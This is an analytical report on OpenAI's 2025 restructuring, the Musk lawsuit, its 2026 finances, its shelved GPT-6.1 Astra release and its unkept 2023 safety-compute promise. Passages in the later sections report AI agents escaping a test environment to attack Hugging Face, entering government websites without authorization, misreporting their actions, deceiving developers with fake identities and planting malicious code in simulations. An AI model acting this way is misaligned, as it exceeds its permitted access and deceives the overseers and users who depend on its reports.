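The company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft received about 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%. All of them own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Microsoft's shares were worth about ten times what it had invested.

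The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps and got a fixed share of the whole company. Whether it gained depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In an invented example, the caps of all investors and employees add up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit gets only what is left after them:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
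| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The ordinary shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI's total returns are below about 1.35 times the total of the caps (1 divided by 0.74), and worse if they are above that. So the Foundation swapped a claim that pays only if OpenAI is an enormous success for one that pays in nearly every case. The original promise to share the gains with humanity would also have mattered most if OpenAI were an enormous success.

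Two details make this less bad for the nonprofit. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. And if the caps were going to rise by 20% a year, the nonprofit's old claim was already losing value. The $1 trillion in the example would become $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would get nothing even from a company worth $5 trillion. However, the Foundation's 26% stake will shrink as OpenAI issues new shares.

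Critics thought the price was too low. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI points to the warrant in response. The disagreement is about how likely the outcomes in the bottom rows of the table are, and people who expect AGI soon should want a higher price for the nonprofit than people who don't.

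The Foundation has become much richer. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of the year, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

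Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so it could lose money by blocking a release. If doing so lowered the value of its holdings by 1%, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or 40 times what it gave away in 2025.

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in 2025 under pressure from Delaware and California (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Both states then set conditions for not objecting to the new plan.

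The main ones on safety are these:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.
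- Within a year, a second director of the Foundation had to have no seat on the company's board.

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of share, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's consent to change the mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

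Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's board. Bracy, who leads one of the groups in a coalition critical of OpenAI, presents this as a risk to investors. For the public it looks more like a protection, since the Foundation would lose no money by stopping a release once it had sold its stake. But the Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which carry the power to choose the company's board.

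These conditions are stronger than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duties but narrower than OpenAI's 2019 rules. Those rules put the charter before returns in every decision, whereas now only decisions about safety and security must be based on the mission alone. Bracy notes that OpenAI's articles of incorporation don't define "safety" or "security". Suppose a change to ChatGPT makes people use it more and also makes some of them dependent on it. The directors can't consider profit if they treat this as a safety issue, but they can if they treat it as a product decision.

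### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

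The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw emails, text messages and diary entries, some of which bear on why OpenAI changed. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk told him that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The evidence from 2017 shows the founders arguing over how to raise billions of dollars and who would be in charge. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had supported a for-profit arm and objected only when he couldn't control it. If so, Musk also once thought that donations would not be enough.

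Other evidence supports personal gain as a motive but doesn't prove it. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company, but he held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in businesses such as the energy company Helion and the chip company Cerebras, which have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. One of the stated aims in 2019 was to give staff a stake, so the change would have made the founders rich whether they wanted to fund the mission or enrich themselves.

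On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Musk said he hadn't realized there had been a breach until late 2022, but the jury concluded that he had known enough well before then. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

The court therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the gifts had no conditions. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, cites a colleague's pre-verdict view that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. The judge excluded most evidence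 about AI safety, so the trial reveals little about whether the conversion made OpenAI less careful. She also remarked on the irony that Musk was building a for-profit AI company himself.

### Whether the mission needed this capital

OpenAI argues that it needs very large sums to pursue its mission and that investors won't provide them on the old terms. In a statement supporting the plan, it said the change would let it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". This argument has considerable merit. OpenAI was losing money, had signed large computing contracts, and stood to lose funding from SoftBank if it kept the caps past SoftBank's deadline. Investors who disliked a cap could also put their money into Anthropic, which has none and relies instead on a trust with a say in choosing its directors.

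The first gap in the argument is that the caps had not cut OpenAI off from capital. Microsoft invested $13 billion under the old structure, and SoftBank would have provided $20 billion even if the caps had stayed. The terms show that keeping the caps would have cost OpenAI a lot of money, but they don't show that OpenAI would have had to stop its work.

Second, the defense assumes that OpenAI itself has to stay at the frontier. The mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, which does not obviously depend on who builds it. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it would be willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. A smaller OpenAI could have served the mission through such a merger or through safety research. Its leaders could reply that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how others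 build AI, which may be true, but every lab can make the same argument.

The need for capital also poorly explains OpenAI's original plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. SoftBank's published condition concerned how profits would be divided, and it paid in full with the nonprofit still in control. The investors of 2024, who included Microsoft and SoftBank, may have wanted more. But when the attorneys general got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit's oversight as a protection for the public, both companies accepted the result.

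### Whether the new structure has changed any decision

The conversion has affected the board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as a director without a vote on the company's board, and put him on the safety committee. The agreement required such an appointment by late October, but it did not require someone so critical of the industry. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

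OpenAI Report Card, a website on which critics graded the company's first year under the agreement, gives it less credit. It points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on the company's board. These directors are supposed to put the mission first in one role and seek a higher valuation in the other. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. The critics also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, some of them before the new structure existed. They complain that it dropped safety from its mission statement, but this probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum with California keeps the mission unchanged in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

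In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee's oversight did not prevent this, and California is investigating. A single failure isn't enough to tell whether the old structure would have done better.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the best candidate for a decision that the new structure changed. The company told Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that it shelved the model because it fell short on safety. The committee has the power to impose such a decision, but *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) treats it as OpenAI's own choice, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, was the person who explained it. The committee may have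 pressed for it in private, or Jain's team may have expected the committee to object. OpenAI might also have done the same with no committee at all. A release that management wanted and the committee stopped would be stronger evidence, but no such case is publicly known.

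## OpenAI in 2026: long computing contracts, short-lived models and a shelved release

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. About $19 billion went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Most of the rest paid for running the models. A company can end losses like these fairly quickly if it is free to cut spending, for example by training a smaller model the next year. OpenAI is losing that freedom because it has signed contracts for compute that last for years. It plans to pay for them by selling models that rivals can overtake within weeks.

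### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. The two figures may not cover the same things, so part of the 43% increase could reflect different definitions, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Both figures are plans that OpenAI can change. Its reported commitments are harder to get out of and total about $750 billion through 2030.

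Labs commit so far ahead because data centers take years to build and the builders want a customer before they borrow. A lab can therefore have more compute on order than its current revenue can support and still be short of compute today. In September 2026, heavy use of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could keep serving existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

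Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, $750 billion is $150 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November 2026 was about $50 billion, a third of that. The comparison assumes equal payments, all made by OpenAI itself, and constant revenue. None of these assumptions is quite right.

The payments have to rise over time. OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, so its total cash spending would be about $81 billion. Even if all of that went on compute, payments in the other four years would have to average $167 billion a year to reach $750 billion.

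OpenAI expects revenue to rise too, to $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. If it grows at a steady percentage rate between those years, the five-year total is about $880 billion, though this is rough because the two forecasts date from different months. The contracts look affordable on that path, but they leave little room for error. If revenue were 20% lower in every year, OpenAI would take in about $176 billion less in all. In July it expected to burn $278 billion over the five years. With costs unchanged, the shortfall would raise that to $454 billion, an increase of more than three fifths in the money OpenAI has to find elsewhere. The true effect would be smaller, since fewer sales also mean less spending on inference, and suppliers sometimes renegotiate.

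OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, although its computing plans had grown since February. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. The software company Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfill a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data center project in Ohio where OpenAI is the tenant.

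If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle's and Nvidia's shareholders and lenders would bear some of the loss. Unlike bystanders such as a power plant's neighbors, they expect a return for taking the risk. But OpenAI's accounts understate how much money now depends on its growth. On December 4 the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as worries about OpenAI's finances increased.

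### A funding round that stalled

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI closed the largest private fundraising round on record, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors wanted to buy, so it cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion, and it extended the deadline. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) links the poor response to a wider loss of confidence, after heavy selling of shares in Google, Amazon and Intel.

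OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public. When asked on September 15 whether the listing might move to 2027, Altman answered, "I would say not 2026." The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, which gave investors audited accounts to compare with OpenAI's claims. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

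OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate of burn, which is 80% higher than OpenAI expected at the start of the year. But if OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026 and its five-year burn forecast of $278 billion holds, the remaining $233 billion is about $100 billion more than it has. It will need investors or lenders again before 2030 even if everything goes to plan, and each quarter's growth affects the terms they offer.

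OpenAI's revenue grew quickly until the autumn. Revenue in the third quarter was about 50% higher than in the second, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The company's third-quarter operating loss was $13.5 billion, on revenue of roughly $10 billion.

Fixed contracts limit what a company can cut when revenue falls short. For example, a company might break even with costs of 100 a year, 80 of them under contract. If its revenue then drops by 20, it has to cut all of the other 20 unless it can renegotiate or find new money. Managers can still cut safety tests, research staff and the time between finishing a model and selling it.

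### Why models lose value quickly

The best-known case of a model losing its advantage is OpenAI's o1. On January 20, 2025, six weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI charged developers $60 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that o1 produced. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the same number from R1, and it published the model's weights. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day because investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips.

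Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at a price 93% below o1's. OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the date is not evidence that it rushed the release or shortened any tests. Competition from DeepSeek may well have influenced the price.

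Prices have kept falling since. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, falls about 13-fold a year. That is equivalent to a steady fall of about 19% a month.

Suppose a lab has to cut its price at that rate to keep its customers, and they use the model equally heavily every month. A model that earns 100 in its first month earns 81 in its second, 65 in its third and 53 in its fourth. Over its whole life it earns about 520. The share it has earned after $t$ months is

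$$1 - 13^{-t/12}$$

which reaches one half after 3.2 months. The model could stay on sale for years, but most of the money comes in the first few months.

Delay is expensive for the same reason. The market price keeps falling while the lab runs its tests, so a model released two months late earns 65 in its first month instead of 100. The lab loses the 100 and 81 it would have earned in the first two months, which is 181 out of 520, or 35% of the model's lifetime revenue.

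Cheaper AI also attracts more use, and demand for chips went on rising after January 2025. If use grows, revenue falls more slowly than the price:

| Growth in use per year | Monthly fall in revenue | Time to earn half the lifetime revenue | Revenue lost to a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 3.2 months | 35% |
| Threefold | 12% | 5.7 months | 22% |
| Sixfold | 6% | 10.8 months | 12% |

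With 13-fold growth, revenue wouldn't fall at all. The table assumes that use grows across the whole market, whether or not the lab has released its new model. If use grows instead because people gradually discover this particular model, that growth can start only at release. A two-month delay then still cuts revenue by 35%, because the model has as many users at each point after release as it would have had without the delay, but sells at a 35% lower price.

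OpenAI's income also depends on how customers pay. A business that pays per token spends more when it uses the model more, but a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month regardless of use, so extra use only adds to OpenAI's inference costs. However, the price of a subscription doesn't fall by 19% a month. OpenAI announced on December 2 that it had passed 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and their subscriptions make its income steadier than the calculation implies, though also slower to grow.

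The calculation is about revenue. A lab loses less profit than revenue, because its cost of running a model also falls as chips and software improve. Frontier labs also don't usually cut a model's price month after month. They lose customers in jumps, when a rival releases something better or cheaper. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it matched the best Claude model on a broad test of ability at 40% of the cost per task. OpenAI lost that cost advantage nineteen days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was nearly as good as that Claude model for most tasks and had an API price 60% lower. (The API is the connection through which developers build a model into their own software.) In mid-October Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's API price.

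### The release OpenAI called off

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI had strong financial reasons to release it on time. The company had also spent the summer dealing with models that took unauthorized actions.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

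The new precautions used scarce compute. Monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026), so the same chips do about 17% less of the monitored work. Constantin also reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more tests, then released it on September 3, initially to a limited group of organizations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

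Later in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. The second failing makes the first worse, because a user who can't trust a model's account of its work may never find out that it overstepped.

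Part of the problem was closely related to what would have made the model sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A persistent agent finishes long jobs that others abandon, but it may also try to bypass restrictions that get in its way.

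OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the money it had spent on training wasn't wasted. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Early testers disliked them. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer said they were almost unusable for really complex tasks. The developer Theo Browne published a letter to OpenAI explaining why he hated GPT-6.2 Astra, though he admired its ability to operate a computer. Altman admitted that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and collaborate with. On Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier.

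Sales through OpenRouter were weak too. In the week ending December 3, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending there, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these figures probably exaggerate what happened in OpenAI's business as a whole.

### What the shelving cost and what the weak successor cost

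OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the November figure about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of roughly $62.5 billion. That fits an October report that OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, since growth at a constant monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach about $62.6 billion by the end of November.

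The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, but it was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two months. With steady growth, the target for November 17 would have been nearly $60 billion. If revenue was flat throughout, about three quarters of the gap had opened before GPT-6.2 went on sale. The model's reception may explain why OpenAI failed to catch up afterwards, but something else went wrong in October.

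The shelved GPT-6.1 is an obvious candidate. If we treat GPT-6.2 as the same product released late, the delay was between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. By the earlier calculation, the loss is 11 to 28% of the model's lifetime revenue if use stays constant, and 7 to 17% if use grows threefold. OpenAI lost less than that overall because it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and some customers who would have moved to GPT-6.1 stayed with Astra instead. Jackson notes that some users responded to the announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic. Such promises are easy to make, and nobody has published figures on how many users kept them.

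Competition is at least as good an explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 came out six days before OpenAI announced the shelving, and in its fourth week it took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter, more than GPT-6 Astra ever had. Demand for AI wasn't weak, since Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone. GPT-6.1 might have kept some of those customers, but it would still have faced a popular rival and, from the middle of the month, a cheap one from Google.

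Another uncertainty is whether OpenAI set the target before or after it called off the release. If it was before, the target probably included income from GPT-6.1, and the shelving explains part of the shortfall. If it was after, OpenAI had already allowed for the missing model, and the shortfall must have another cause. The September baseline may also have been too high. Landymore describes OpenAI's method as adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection based on recent use. GPT-6 launched in September, so the projection would have treated any brief surge in use as if it would last all year.

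OpenAI's losses from caution and from a disappointing product also overlap. OpenAI may have made GPT-6.2 less persistent to correct the failings of GPT-6.1, and users may have disliked the result. The pause in September may have left less time to improve it. In a statement of November 30, OpenAI wrote that suspending the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The claim is plausible, although OpenAI had a reason to stress the harm because it was arguing for limits on the whole industry, and the statement was about the pause rather than the shelved release. The best reading of the autumn is that restraint lost OpenAI some sales in October and perhaps lowered the quality of its product in November, and that it would have lost customers to better rival products anyway.

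The shortfall is modest so far. If revenue stayed flat while the target rose steadily, OpenAI took in about $1 billion less than planned in October and November together, or about 2% of its cash burn for the year. The effect on fundraising could be much larger, because OpenAI was asking investors to value it at 25 times its annualized revenue, and only fast growth justifies such a price.

### Whether OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back

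Shelving GPT-6.1 may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers, whom OpenAI was trying hard to win from Anthropic. The two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed also matter directly to paying customers, because a company that lets an agent into its systems is likely to be the first victim if the agent exceeds its instructions and hides that it did so. A lab that cared only about profit might therefore have shelved this model too, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were safe for its customers and dangerous to everyone else.

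OpenAI also gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. It had also been short of compute that month, so it might have struggled to serve many new customers.

GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. On the day OpenAI called off GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often appeared to recognize that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI held back a model that wasn't earning anything yet and kept selling one that was, although both had shown similar faults. Withdrawing a product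 that customers already rely on does them some harm, which is a legitimate reason to treat the two differently, but it also costs the company far more money than holding back an unreleased one.

The timing makes a publicity stunt unlikely, though some people suspected one because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been the natural attraction. Jackson points out that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems at the time, and OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion that month. The announcement also came a day before the White House meeting on AI safety, where a recent example of restraint was useful to have, but OpenAI could have made a good impression there with a smaller sacrifice.

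Fear of an incident and concern for safety would both have led OpenAI to shelve the release, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell them apart. The decision does count against the simplest version of the race model, in which a lab cuts its precautions when a rival catches up, because OpenAI held back just after Anthropic had caught up.

The pressure has increased since then. In early December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that until the company goes public, its main measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. According to Huxiu, this means prioritizing work that brings in more revenue soon. On December 2 OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which Musk now owns and which is now called Grok Build. It's unclear how far the new measure applies to OpenAI's safety teams, but a test that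 delays a release by two months lowers time-discounted revenue even if the model passes.

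## OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research

A lab short of compute has to ration it among its own teams as well as its customers. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute to research on controlling AI that is more capable than people. Ten months later, it disbanded the team it had created to lead that research, and people familiar with the team said it never received most of the promised compute.

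OpenAI called the team Superalignment. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* said that AI much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and that the company had no way to control it. The usual training methods rely on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

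The kind of safety research the team planned needs a lot of chips. The team intended to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Along the way, it would use AI to help judge other AI's work, search automatically for bad behavior, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

### What OpenAI promised

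The announcement committed OpenAI to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's compute over the four years, because "to date" covers only the compute secured by July 2023, and the total keeps growing.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total doubled every nine months. If it set aside 20 units for safety and kept them there, their share of the total after $t$ months would be

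$$20\% \times 2^{-t/9}$$

The share falls to 10% after nine months and 5% after eighteen. By July 2027 OpenAI would have about 4,000 units, and the 20 units would be 0.5% of them.

Even this may be too generous a reading. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. With the same invented numbers, the three versions look like this:

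| Set aside for safety | Share in July 2023 | Share in May 2024 | Share in July 2027 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units throughout | 20% | 9.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 units throughout | 5% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

"Secured" is ambiguous too. If it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promise was larger. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units and another 300 on order, 20% would be 80 units instead of 20.

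The promise also covered work on aligning superintelligence by any team, not only the Superalignment team. OpenAI called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute, so it could count the compute they used for this purpose toward the promise.

Leike seems to have taken the promise seriously. He wrote at the time that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, asking leading machine learning researchers to switch to alignment. It benefited in recruitment and reputation at once, but would provide the computing power over four years.

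### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

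The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. But one of the sources said the shortage of computing power had prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months.

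Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, so nobody outside the company can check how many chips the team got. But Leike's public statement supports the sources' account, and they took a financial risk by talking. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose stock they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change the paperwork. While the provision was in place, it made the public less likely to learn of a broken promise.

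Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on how one reads it. If the promise meant 20% in each year, the company broke it within the first year. If OpenAI could provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it still had until July 2027, although it had already disbanded the team that was supposed to use most of it.

### Why the chips went elsewhere

A lab can't get many more chips within a quarter. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, 30 to develop its next model and 10 for safety research. Customers suddenly want 5 more. The lab can estimate the sales it would lose by turning them away, or the delay and cost of taking the 5 units from the next model. If it takes them from safety research, its accounts would show no loss, even if safety research would have been the most valuable use of them for the public.

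A company that makes a four-year promise has to keep it through 16 quarterly decisions of this kind. Growth also makes it tempting to wait, because a fixed number of chips is half as large a share of the company's total nine months later. A manager who delays giving the safety team its chips can reasonably say each quarter that they will soon be much easier to spare.

OpenAI was in this position in late 2023. It stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month from mid-November because it couldn't keep up with demand. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened around then.

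They connected it with the board's failed attempt to fire Altman that month. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work after Altman came back. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, since the team may have been short of chips all along and then lost its best advocate just as chips became scarcer. Internal politics would then help explain why this team lost out, but politics matters this much only when compute is scarce.

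Competition from other labs explains the shortfall less well than the simpler possibility that safety research had no return the company could measure. OpenAI refused many of these requests for computing power while GPT-4 had no clear equal, so it was giving safety research less than it had promised even when it had a lead. But its managers may have expected Google to catch up soon, and they may have thought that any pause in developing models would lose them the lead.

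A scientific disagreement could also explain part of it. In their public reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on working out in theory how to control future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the argument for this move seriously but thought critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it. But they also have to compete directly with those people's projects, and outsiders have more difficulty seeing how much safety research the company does.

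In the summer of 2024 Altman restated the promise on X, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This version left out the words "secured to date", so it could mean far more compute, about 800 units by July 2027 in the earlier example instead of 20. But "safety efforts" is also a much wider category than aligning superintelligence. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 takes up about a sixth of the compute in the work it covers. OpenAI could get most of the way to 20% by counting such monitoring, without doing any more of the research it originally described.

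### Testimony from the 2026 trial

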